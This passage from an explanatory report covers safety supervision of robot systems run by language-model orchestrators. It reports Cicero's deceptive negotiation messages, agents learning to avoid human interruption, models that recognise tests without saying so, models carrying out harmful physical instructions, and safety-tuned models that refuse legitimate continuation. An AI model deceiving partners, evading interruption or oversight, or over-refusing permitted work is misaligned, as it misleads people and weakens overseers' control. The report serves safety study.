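| Penalty when five versions of the model disagree | 61% |
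| Round-trip check | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

The round-trip check tests whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. A small separate network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates how much total movement would lead from one to the other. If a plan calls for pushing a cup 30 centimetres, but the predicted states match a push of 10, the plan gets a penalty. The network estimates the total because these models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place. The planner then minimizes

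predicted cost + λ · r

where r is the average squared mismatch between the planned and estimated totals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The check does not have to recognize every bad plan. It only has to penalize bad plans enough more than good ones to change which plan wins.

The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a good plan, and in one case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. A team should therefore measure how often its planner loses good plans before adding the check.

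Replanning also helps. The agent carries out some of its plan, looks again and makes a new one. On Wall, with each search stopped after 10 rounds, replanning raised success to 88% by the second plan, and adding the round-trip check made almost no difference. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube, replanning alone reached 70% success, and adding the check raised this to 81%. But replanning works only if the agent can still recover after acting on the first plan, as a robot can after a wrong turn but not after spilling tea.

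### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

On Wall, the planner had the right goal but predicted the wrong events. A planner can also predict events correctly and score them wrongly. Write ŝ for the predicted outcome, s for the real one, R̂ for the planner's reward model and R for the reward that the designer intended. The planner's overestimate has two parts:

event error = R̂(ŝ) − R̂(s)

reward error = R̂(s) − R(s)

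An engineer can separate a planner's event error from its reward error by carrying out the plan in a simulator or a supervised trial, then scoring the actual outcome with the planner's own reward model. The event error is the difference between this score and the one the planner predicted. The reward error is the difference between this score and a person's judgement of the same outcome. Both need checking because the search favours plans for which either error is large.

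Correcting the world model's predictions without correcting the reward model can make behaviour worse. Suppose the owner wants the tea kept, but the reward model gives 1 for emptying the cup and 0.8 for moving it safely to the counter. The world model wrongly predicts that pouring the tea into the sink will work only half the time. Pouring then has an expected reward of 0.5, so the planner moves the cup to the counter. After engineers improve the world model, it correctly predicts that pouring has a 95% chance of success. The expected reward of pouring rises to 0.95, and the robot pours the tea away.

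Ngo and colleagues describe this danger for planners with a biased reward model. They offer it as a theoretical possibility and don't estimate how often it happens. It is still a good reason to repeat the tests of the reward model whenever the world model improves, even if nobody has changed the reward.

### How far ahead to plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the exploitation of wrong predictions formally. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) its expected reward according to the world model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

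J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper proves that, on large, continuous sets of policies, a model reverses the order of at least one pair unless it ranks every pair correctly or all policies tie in either the model's ranking or the correct one. A model therefore cannot avoid reversals on these sets by treating only some unequal policies as ties. The theorem does not establish how large the resulting loss is or whether a planner will encounter the reversal.

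A second result shows how long a plan can be before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any event at the next step, from any state and action. Let ε be the size of reversal that the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than H, a policy that scores more than ε higher than another in the model is never more than ε worse in reality. With ε = 1, H is 11 steps if probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point, and 6 steps if they are off by at most 4.

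The proof assumes a finite number of states, and δ is a worst case that would be hard to measure for a model that predicts camera images. The formula is more useful for showing that plans should be shorter when the model is less accurate.

### Testing a policy inside a video model

A world model can also test a policy before a robot moves. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google's video generator Veo 2, which they had trained further on robot recordings. A vision-language-action model (VLA) chose movements, Veo generated what the robot's four cameras would show next, and the cycle repeated for 8 seconds. People then watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The VLAs were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device that had learned from demonstrations, so the study did not test components trained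 by reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, covering eight saved versions of the policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. A team could therefore use such a simulator to choose between versions, but not to establish that one of them succeeds 95% of the time.

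They also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar scenes, then built those scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. Predicted and real success rates were closely correlated (0.86). The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot went towards a banana. However, all five versions tested did badly with unfamiliar targets, which made them harder to rank.

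To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues searched for scenes that would bring out harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only the scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

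These repetitions confirm the simulator's warnings, but they do not show how many dangers it missed. Finding that out would require real tests of scenes that looked safe in simulation. Misses are likely for several reasons. Veo had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. A danger that develops after 8 seconds, such as a cloth left on a hot stove, would not appear. And because the simulated robots failed more often than the real ones, some may have failed before they reached the dangerous part of a task.

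Good rankings also do not show that the simulator is safe to train in. Its errors have little chance to affect a choice among eight policies, but they would have far more chance to affect a policy trained on thousands of simulated episodes.

### Cicero, a planner with a language model as its spokesman

Meta's Cicero reversed the usual division of labour, because its planner set the intentions and its language model wrote messages to fit them. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players negotiate in private, make promises that nothing obliges them to keep, and then all move at once. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero handled a turn:

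1. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player would do.
2. It chose the best action for Cicero against those predictions, and an action that it wanted the recipient of the message to take.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit both actions.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the planned actions or lowered the expected value of Cicero's plan.
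5. The planner repeated its calculations after every message sent or received, and Cicero played the latest plan when the turn ended.

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games between people. The planner's value function came from reinforcement learning in games that Cicero played against itself, with a penalty for straying from human play. Without this penalty, the planner might have learned a style that human allies could not work with. In planning, Cicero assumed that each player i chooses a policy π_i to maximize

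u_i − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where u_i is the player's expected value, τ_i is a policy that imitates what people do after such a conversation, and D_KL measures how far π_i departs from it.

Cicero chose its own move by a similar rule, with λ set to only 0.003. If the conversation made one move 100 times less likely than another, the less likely move lost 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, in value. Cicero's messages therefore had some influence on its choice of move, but the value of a better move could easily outweigh it.

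In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their main evidence is that Cicero, by design, based its messages on the move it planned to make at that moment. Experts judged that 93% of messages were consistent with the plan even before filtering. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, went further and said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

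Park and colleagues found counterexamples in the game transcripts. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, Cicero went offline for 10 minutes because of a technical fault and later told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

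Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured broken promises in 24 new games, of which Cicero won 20. Their program compared the moves players promised in messages with the moves they then made. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew a bot was playing, which may have made them more suspicious.

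These figures suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, but the measurement was rough. About half of the messages that the program flagged were false alarms. It missed 29% of the broken commitments and could not detect false promises of alliance that named no particular move. A rate per message also does not measure how much harm each broken promise did, even though one well-timed betrayal can decide a game.

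Cicero's design explains how both sides found evidence. A promise could match the plan when Cicero sent it and become false a minute later if the planner changed the plan, and no rule required Cicero to tell the other player. The filter on expected value also removed messages that would have given away an attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive partly for this reason, using a definition based on what a system leads others to accept, regardless of what its developers intended. The remark about a girlfriend had a simpler cause, which was that the planner's intentions covered only moves in the game and didn't keep other statements true.

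The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of mind, because the agreement with Germany came first. Whether it was premeditated deception depends on the definition. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero modeled dialogue only in relation to the current turn's actions, not its long-term effect on relationships. Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic pattern that produces false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. By that standard, a planner that rewards winning and a filter that hides attacks can be enough to produce deception, even if every part works as designed.

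The messages also contributed little to Cicero's strength. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's goal came from its value function, and someone who read only the messages would have learned little about that goal.

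### Who sets the goal in SIMA 2

In Google DeepMind's more recent game player, SIMA 2, the source of the goal depends on how people use the agent. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), it plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Its core is a small Gemini model trained mainly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

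In ordinary play, the user sets SIMA 2's goal with an instruction. For harder requests, the larger Gemini Pro can act as the orchestrator, reviewing the recent video at intervals and sending instructions in words to SIMA 2. The two models built a campfire from a diagram this way. The user still chooses the overall goal, but Gemini Pro determines what each part means.

SIMA 2 can also practise without a person. One Gemini model proposes tasks, and another watches each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50 and sometimes exceeded those of people. The same kind of visual critic supplied both these scores and the reward, so a separate measure of success would be better evidence of improvement. A reviewer should read the prompt for the model that proposes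 tasks and the scoring rubric, because the goal in this mode depends on both. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

### Before acting on a recommendation

Before relying on a planner, a team can run Tian and colleagues' test on about 50 problems in a simulator. The team carries out the plan after each round of the search and counts the problems that the planner solves in one round but fails in a later one. If the count is high, the planner needs a repair such as the round-trip check. The team should choose the length of the search by how often the plans succeed when carried out, since predicted cost nearly always falls as the search gets longer.

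When checking an individual recommendation, the orchestrator or reviewer should first find out what the score measures. Cicero's value function measured success in the game, so a high value was not evidence that a move kept a promise. In the kitchen example, a plan's score may leave out the tea. If the score omits something the user asked for, further search will not correct the omission.

A model that played no part in the search should then rescore the winning plan. In the example with 100 equally good plans, the first model overestimates the winner by 2.5 standard deviations, but a second model with independent errors would not overestimate it on average. The errors must be independent for this to work. On Wall, comparing five versions of the world model helped less than the round-trip check, perhaps because all five had learned from the same faulty data. A physics simulator or a person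 may be a better source for the second score than another copy of the model.

Asking the planner for its second-best plan is also useful. If that plan's score is lower by less than the model's usual error, the ranking is weak evidence of which plan is better, and the one that is easier to undo is the safer choice. For instance, if the planner slightly favours emptying a cup into the sink over carrying it to the counter, the robot might carry it to the counter.

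The harness should save the engine's output, including the predicted states, scores and rejected alternatives, alongside the orchestrator's explanation. Cicero's language model wrote its messages to fit moves that the planner had already chosen. An explanation written to fit a move the engine has already picked should not count as an independent check on that move.

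## Supervising delegated work while it runs

A plan can be safe when the orchestrator approves it and become dangerous while a component carries it out. For example, someone may reach into the basket where the component is about to put a knife, or a wet mug may start to slip. Whether the orchestrator can prevent harm depends on how quickly it detects the change and responds.

### How much happens between two looks

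Berman and colleagues estimate a rate of 83 commands a second for a legged robot, so much can happen while a model computes an answer. The table below combines this rate with response times from three sources. *LEASH* adds safety gates to robots that language models control. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as navigators in simulated streets. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check whether each step of a robot's task succeeded. The last column assumes an arm that moves 25 centimetres a second.

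| What the model is doing | Time per answer | Commands to a legged robot | Distance the arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian checks a step, answer only | 0.68 s | 56 | 17 cm |
| A fast decision model reviews an action | 1.5 to 2 s | 125 to 166 | 38 to 50 cm |
| Guardian checks a step, with written reasoning | 4.3 s | 357 | 1.1 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 navigates, medium reasoning | 5.8 s | 481 | 1.5 m |
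| GPT-6 Luna reviews an action | 12 s | 996 | 3 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 navigates, higher reasoning | 51.9 s | 4,308 | 13 m |

A robot arm could carry a dripping mug across a laptop before most of these models finished one answer, and the answer would describe a scene that had already changed.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this delay with eight models on 36 routes. The streets contained pedestrians, vehicles and hazards such as oil, and at each step the model chose to move, turn or wait. In one version, the simulator paused while the model computed its answer. In the other, the street kept moving. These are the results in the most crowded setting:

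| | Street paused | Street moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the model computed | 0 | 34.31 |

Judged by arrivals alone, performance improved slightly. The model with the fewest collisions also changed, from Inkling when the street paused to Fable when it kept moving, so a test in a paused simulator is a poor way to choose a supervisor.

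Higher reasoning settings made the trips more dangerous. Collisions during the agent's own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions while the model computed rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Across the eight models, average response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collisions.

The two versions also used different prompts, so timing may not explain the whole difference. More importantly, the agents had no faster controller to move them aside while the model computed. Most hybrid robots have one, so the results show the danger of relying on the orchestrator alone.

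Xu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to navigate with a fixed three-second delay. After reinforcement learning on recorded trips, including some of its own, the model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 6.7 for a version that only imitated an expert and 17.8 for the untrained model. Training can therefore reduce the danger of a known delay, at least on the 16 simulated tasks tested.

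### Gates before each step

LEASH gives the language model that plans the robot's actions permission for only one thing at a time. Three gates grant this permission:

- The task gate reviews the person's request, together with the current camera images, before planning begins.
- The action gate reviews each movement or skill before the robot starts it.
- The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours.

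For each review, a decision model returns a safety score, s, between 0 and 1. This kind of model is fast because it only gives a score and doesn't write an explanation. The gate then applies a threshold, τ:

allow if s > τ, and reject if s ≤ τ

The threshold is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. A score of 0.4 would block a movement but allow the robot to let go of a cup. A team that wants the strictest review for actions it cannot undo would need to change these values.

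Only the task gate can end the task. If either of the other two gates rejects an action, the planner observes the scene again and proposes a different action. It receives notice of the rejection, but not the score or a reason.

The planner and the gates all receive the same written policy of 13 safety rules. One rule prohibits carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry. In one simulated task, a laptop stands between a cup of water and its coaster. The movement controller needs no information about laptops, because the action gate rejects the direct route and the planner finds another. The commit gate checks that the cup is above the coaster before the gripper opens.

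Under the policy, the planner also must not resubmit an unchanged action in the hope of approval. Even changed proposals are risky if the planner makes enough of them. If a gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals will get through. A long search finds the errors in a world model in a similar way.

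### What RoboRisk measured

The same researchers built a benchmark called RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. It covers five abilities:

- refusing a harmful request, such as putting a phone in water
- finding a safe way to do an acceptable task, such as moving a cup around a laptop
- reacting to events, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell
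- ignoring instructions planted in the scene, such as a note that tells the robot to hand someone a knife
- remembering earlier facts, such as an allergy or a dose of medicine already given

Each planner attempted each simulated task three times, with and without LEASH, and people judged the results. Near misses counted as harm, so a robot that carried milk over a phone failed even if nothing spilled. A safe success meant completing an acceptable task safely, or stopping when that was the right response.

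| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

Without LEASH, about two thirds of Astra's harmful runs came from acceptable tasks that needed a safer plan. A filter that screened only for harmful requests would have missed most of these.

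For Astra and Sol, LEASH increased the average time per run by 1.66%, from 245.21 to 249.28 seconds, and the gates cost about half a cent per run. The percentage increase in time is small partly because the planners were already slow. A two-second review adds little to a four-minute run, but it would be far too slow inside a balance controller.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planners without LEASH also lacked the safety policy, and no test used the policy alone. The task gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves. A team could run the missing comparison on its own robot by adding the policy first and the gates later.

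LEASH reports that the action and commit gates were right at least 98% of the time, but this figure covers only the actions they approved, and nobody knows what the rejected actions would have done. Strong planners also propose few unsafe actions once they have the policy, so even a lenient gate would look accurate. With Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on which decision model reviewed them.

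On the real arm, each planner attempted all 13 tasks once per condition. Harmful runs fell to none for Astra (from two), Sol (from five), Claude Opus 5.5 (from three) and Gemini 4 Argon (from two), and from ten to five for Grok 4.7. These samples are small, and a robot that causes harm in one run out of five would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time.

Some of the safe runs were not very useful. Every planner except Grok declined to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or pass it a small knife when working without LEASH, and none of those planners completed either task with LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with an object such as a phone, the models started work at once.

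The main limitation for hybrid systems is that the commit gate monitors only pouring and gripper opening. LEASH acknowledges that other hazards inside long skills go unmonitored. If a VLA rinses a mug as one skill, the action gate reviews the skill before it starts, but nothing checks whether the mug drips on a laptop halfway through. The benchmark mainly tested language models that controlled robot arms directly, so it is weak evidence about supervising a component trained by reinforcement learning.

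Shorter skills allow more reviews, but they also make the component start from unfamiliar positions more often. A team could instead add pauses at the dangerous points in a particular skill, such as when a wet mug leaves the sink.

### Models rarely object once they are moving

RoboHarm, a benchmark from the robot evaluation group Robocurve, gives designers little reason to expect that, without gates, an orchestrator will refuse a dangerous task or stop when it notices the danger. Three models controlled a real two-armed robot and received five dangerous instructions 20 times each. Some instructions sounded harmless, such as "put the can on the burner", where the can contained compressed air.

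*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in the 300 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of them, all when told to stab a baby doll. GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 tasks. It attempted the harmful action in 97% of its trials (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*).

The third model, MolmoAct2, is a VLA with no way to refuse in words. It completed only 6 tasks, mostly because it lacked the skill to do more. A more capable version might do more harm, so the low completion rate should not count as evidence of safety. Popular AI also notes that it is not fully clear from the records whether the appliances had power or what the containers held, so the results are evidence of what the models tried to do, not of how much damage they would have caused.

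A larger study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), followed in October with 864 trials of six models on the real robot. In text, these models refused 72% of requests for help with the same tasks. On the robot, they refused 18% of trials when they set the gripper's position. Only three of the models set joint angles, and they refused 41% of those trials.

Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started. In 11 of those 12, the sign of danger was already visible in the first image. The models seem to judge the task at the beginning and rarely reconsider. In the 174 trials where they agreed to heat the can, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

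Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, suggests that the control loop is part of the reason models carry out harmful instructions. Each call asks the model for the next movement towards the goal. The model can give up if the goal is impossible, but the loop has no step for deciding whether to pursue the goal at all. Astra controlled a small physical robot arm through such a loop and received instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket". It attempted the harm in all 15 trials without refusing, and completed it in four. Across 464 calls, its recorded reasoning mentioned the harm three times.

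Grover then showed Astra the starting images from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Astra declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison. The extra question adds little overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

However, the instructions named the hazard fairly clearly, and the check ran on recorded images, so it provides little evidence about dangers that appear during a task. To catch those, the harness has to repeat the query with new images, as LEASH does before each action, and the query should be about safety instead of the next movement.

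### Can the orchestrator tell that the work succeeded?

The orchestrator also needs to know when a component has finished, failed or made a mess. Gemini Robotics ER 2 often misjudges how far a task has progressed. It is better at timing particular events, but its average error is still 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours 50 millilitres a second and stops that late, it adds 48 millilitres too much, which would overflow a nearly full mug but not a half-full one.

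Hansen and Xu report that ER 2's separate check for success or failure now uses continuous video, so it can catch spills and slips during a step. Older checks often compared only still images.

Guardian shows how a team can train a dedicated checker despite having few recordings of failures. Pacaud and colleagues created examples of failure by altering successful recordings. In simulation, they changed the movement so that the gripper missed or picked up the wrong object. With real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another. This produced more than 36,000 examples, including faulty plans.

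Guardian receives the instruction and images from before and after a step, and judges whether the step succeeded. On three sets of real-world recordings it had not trained on, it was right 77% to 86% of the time. GPT-4o, an older general model, scored 77% to 80%.

Pacaud and colleagues then used Guardian to supervise a real robot arm on three tasks. A language model made the plans, and policies trained by imitation carried them out. After a failure, the system could replan or retry up to three times.

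| Checker | Successes without disturbance | Successes when people moved or swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The same base model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Guardian helped most when something unexpected happened. The untrained checker worsened performance on undisturbed tasks because it could not reliably distinguish success from failure and interfered with work that was going well.

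Suppose a component succeeds 80% of the time, and a checker recognizes 90% of successes and 75% of failures. In 100 attempts, the checker accepts 72 successes and 5 failures. About 6% of accepted attempts are failures, compared with 20% of all attempts. But the checker also rejects 8 successes, and these false alarms matter because the robot may repeat the tasks. Rinsing a clean mug again wastes water, but putting a second sleeping pill in someone's milk could be dangerous. The harness should allow automatic repeats only for steps that are safe to do twice.

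Images from before and after a step also miss what happens in between. A robot can splash a laptop while rinsing a mug, and the final image of the sink can still show nothing wrong. Force sensors, water sensors and alarms based on a component's internal activity may catch some of these events sooner.

Noticing a problem is only useful if the orchestrator then chooses a suitable response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 540 decisions that depended on a sequence of images. The models had to choose whether to continue, refuse, ask a question, add safety limits, recover from a failure or call a person. For full credit, they also had to identify the hazard and propose a workable next action.

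Claude Opus 5.5 made fully correct decisions 61.5% of the time, the highest rate, and Astra reached 57.2%. The images came from generated videos and another model scored the answers, so these rates may not carry over to real robots. ASIMOV-Agentic covers similar choices for orchestrators that direct a VLA.

Safety training can also make models too cautious. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 40,000 safety examples, which raised their overall scores. Afterward, neither model continued in any case that needed a safety response, but both held back in 71.9% of the cases where they should have continued.

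### The fast layer beneath

Some protection has to work faster than any language model. Robots usually have a layer of ordinary control software that limits speed, force and distance, and can change a command before it reaches the motors. A control barrier function is one way to build such a layer. Engineers define a function h(s) that is zero or positive when state s is safe. In a version for controllers that act in steps, every action must satisfy

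h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s)

where s′ is the next state and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a mug must stay at least 30 centimetres from a laptop, so h is the distance minus 30. At 50 centimetres, h is 20. If α is 0.1, the mug may move at most 2 centimetres closer in the next step, then 1.8, then 1.62. It slows down as it approaches the limit and never crosses it. If the component proposes a faster movement, the filter replaces it with the closest movement that satisfies the rule.

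This guarantee depends on accurate measurements, a good model of how the robot moves, and at least one available action that satisfies the rule. If the mug is already moving too fast to stop, for example, no such action exists.

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training instead. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, J_R(π), among those whose expected cost, J_C(π), stays below a limit d:

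maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Training can limit the average of a quantity such as collisions per task. A common method maximizes J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected number of collisions per task, and d is the limit. It raises the weight λ whenever J_C exceeds d. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy limited to 0.01 collisions per task can still have ten collisions in 1,000 tasks. It can also collide more often in a kitchen that differs from those in training. A filter that runs during use is therefore still necessary.

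Both methods can enforce only what someone has expressed as a measurable quantity. LEASH gives the example of a path that avoids every collision but ends by putting an electronic device in water. Such a path meets limits on contact and force but still ruins the device. In a RoboRisk test without the gates, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

An engineer could add a minimum distance between phones and water. The filter would then have to detect both reliably, and it would still miss other dangerous combinations, such as a lit candle and a box of paper. Language models are better at identifying such combinations but too slow to control every movement.

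The orchestrator can mark the laptop as something to keep dry before the arm moves, and the fast layer can turn this into a distance limit that it checks at every step. A team should test this handoff separately, because the fast layer won't protect the laptop if the orchestrator marks the wrong object.

### When stopping is dangerous too

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A humanoid robot that freezes mid-step may fall, and a car that receives no command may hit whatever is in front of it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore argues that a safety filter needs both a monitor that detects danger and a fallback policy that can bring the system back to safety.

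They define a margin, ℓ(s), which is positive when the system is safe and negative after a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the system would reach if it did its best to stay safe from then on:

V(s₀) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres a second towards an obstacle 20 metres away, cannot steer around it, and can slow down by 6 metres a second every second. It needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, so its value is 20 − 18.75 = 1.25 metres. If it keeps its speed for a tenth of a second, it travels 1.5 metres and the value falls to −0.25 metres. The car has not touched anything yet, but a collision is now unavoidable. The monitor has to act while the value is still positive, which here leaves less than a tenth of a second.

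Pandya and colleagues train both the monitor and the fallback by reinforcement learning. In simulated driving and online shopping, they report that these filters kept language-model agents away from disasters such as collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance. The margin still has to measure how close the system is to the right kind of failure. In a kitchen, it might include the distance between hot water and a person's hand, and the fallback might put the kettle down instead of stopping with it in the air.

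### Stopping a policy that is still learning

People also need to be able to stop a component without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Roughly, a learning method is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the policy it eventually learns for situations without interruptions.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for bringing a mug to the sink, and each step reduces the value of that reward by 1%. A short route of 10 steps is then worth about 0.90, and a long route of 30 steps about 0.74. But the short route passes a person who, half the time, stops the robot for the rest of the attempt, leaving it with no reward. This lowers the short route's average reward to 0.45. A method that learns from the total reward of its own attempts will come to prefer the long route, so training teaches the robot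 to avoid the person even though nobody gave it that goal.

Q-learning can avoid this. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The second term uses the best action available in the next state, even if a person forces the robot to stand still there. The value of walking towards the person therefore still reflects the chance to continue to the sink, and the short route keeps its value of 0.90.

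A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually took next:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa updates its value estimates using the next action the agent takes. If that action is a forced stop, the low value of standing still spreads back to the steps that led there. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by updating with an action the policy would have chosen without the interruption.

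The result for Q-learning holds only if the robot still gets enough chances to try every action in every state, so people cannot stop it every time. The proof also assumes that the method stores a separate value for each state and action. Modern components instead use neural networks, which can spread an error from one state to others. The training software must also treat a stop as a forced action. If it records the stop as the end of the attempt, with no future reward, Q-learning will also learn to avoid the person.

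Many robot controllers learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy according to the rewards from its own attempts. Unless engineers correct for interruptions, the policy can learn to avoid them. A planner can have the same problem if its world model learns to predict where people stop the robot. A component trained purely by imitation has no reward-based incentive to avoid interruptions, but it may copy detours that its demonstrators took.

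A component that no longer learns cannot pick up this habit from being stopped in someone's kitchen, but the risk returns when a team uses logs from people's kitchens for further training. Deleting the interrupted attempts is a poor solution. People often stop a robot when it is about to do something dangerous, so the remaining data would make the dangerous behaviour look better than it is.

If engineers train an orchestrator on task success while gates block its unsafe actions, they reward it for plans that pass the gates. Some of those plans will be safe, and others will exploit the gates' mistakes. The engineers should therefore keep some independent safety checks out of the training reward and compare their results with the gates' decisions.

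Safe interruptibility also means that the robot learns nothing from being stopped. If someone stops it just before it spills boiling water on a child, the reward must include a separate penalty for the danger. The harness should record the stop as an outside intervention, save the action the policy was about to take, and prompt the person to give the reason separately.

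## Inspecting the orchestrator's reasoning and the component's internals

Cameras and force sensors reveal a problem only after it has had a physical effect. Engineers can also look inside the models, where signs of a wrong goal may appear before the robot moves. The orchestrator leaves a readable record of some of its reasoning and of the calls it sends to the components. A component trained by reinforcement learning usually leaves only activations, the numbers that its neural network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. A single layer of one small maze-solving network produces 32,768 unlabeled activations at every step.

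### What the orchestrator's text can leave out

The orchestrator's calls are the most dependable part of its record because they are exactly what the component received. Its written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it sent them, since a model can make a decision through computation it never writes down. In Grover's tests, Astra declined harmful instructions when asked about them directly, but rarely mentioned the harm in its reasoning while carrying them out.

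This kind of record may become less useful. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding comes from tests on robots, but Astra is the orchestrator in many recent tests of hybrid systems.

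Researchers can also translate a language model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other predicts the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the predicted activations match the originals, so a description that leaves out important information earns a lower reward.

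In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not said so. With a robot's orchestrator, the same method might show that the model had registered the laptop beside the sink, even if the plan never mentioned it. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

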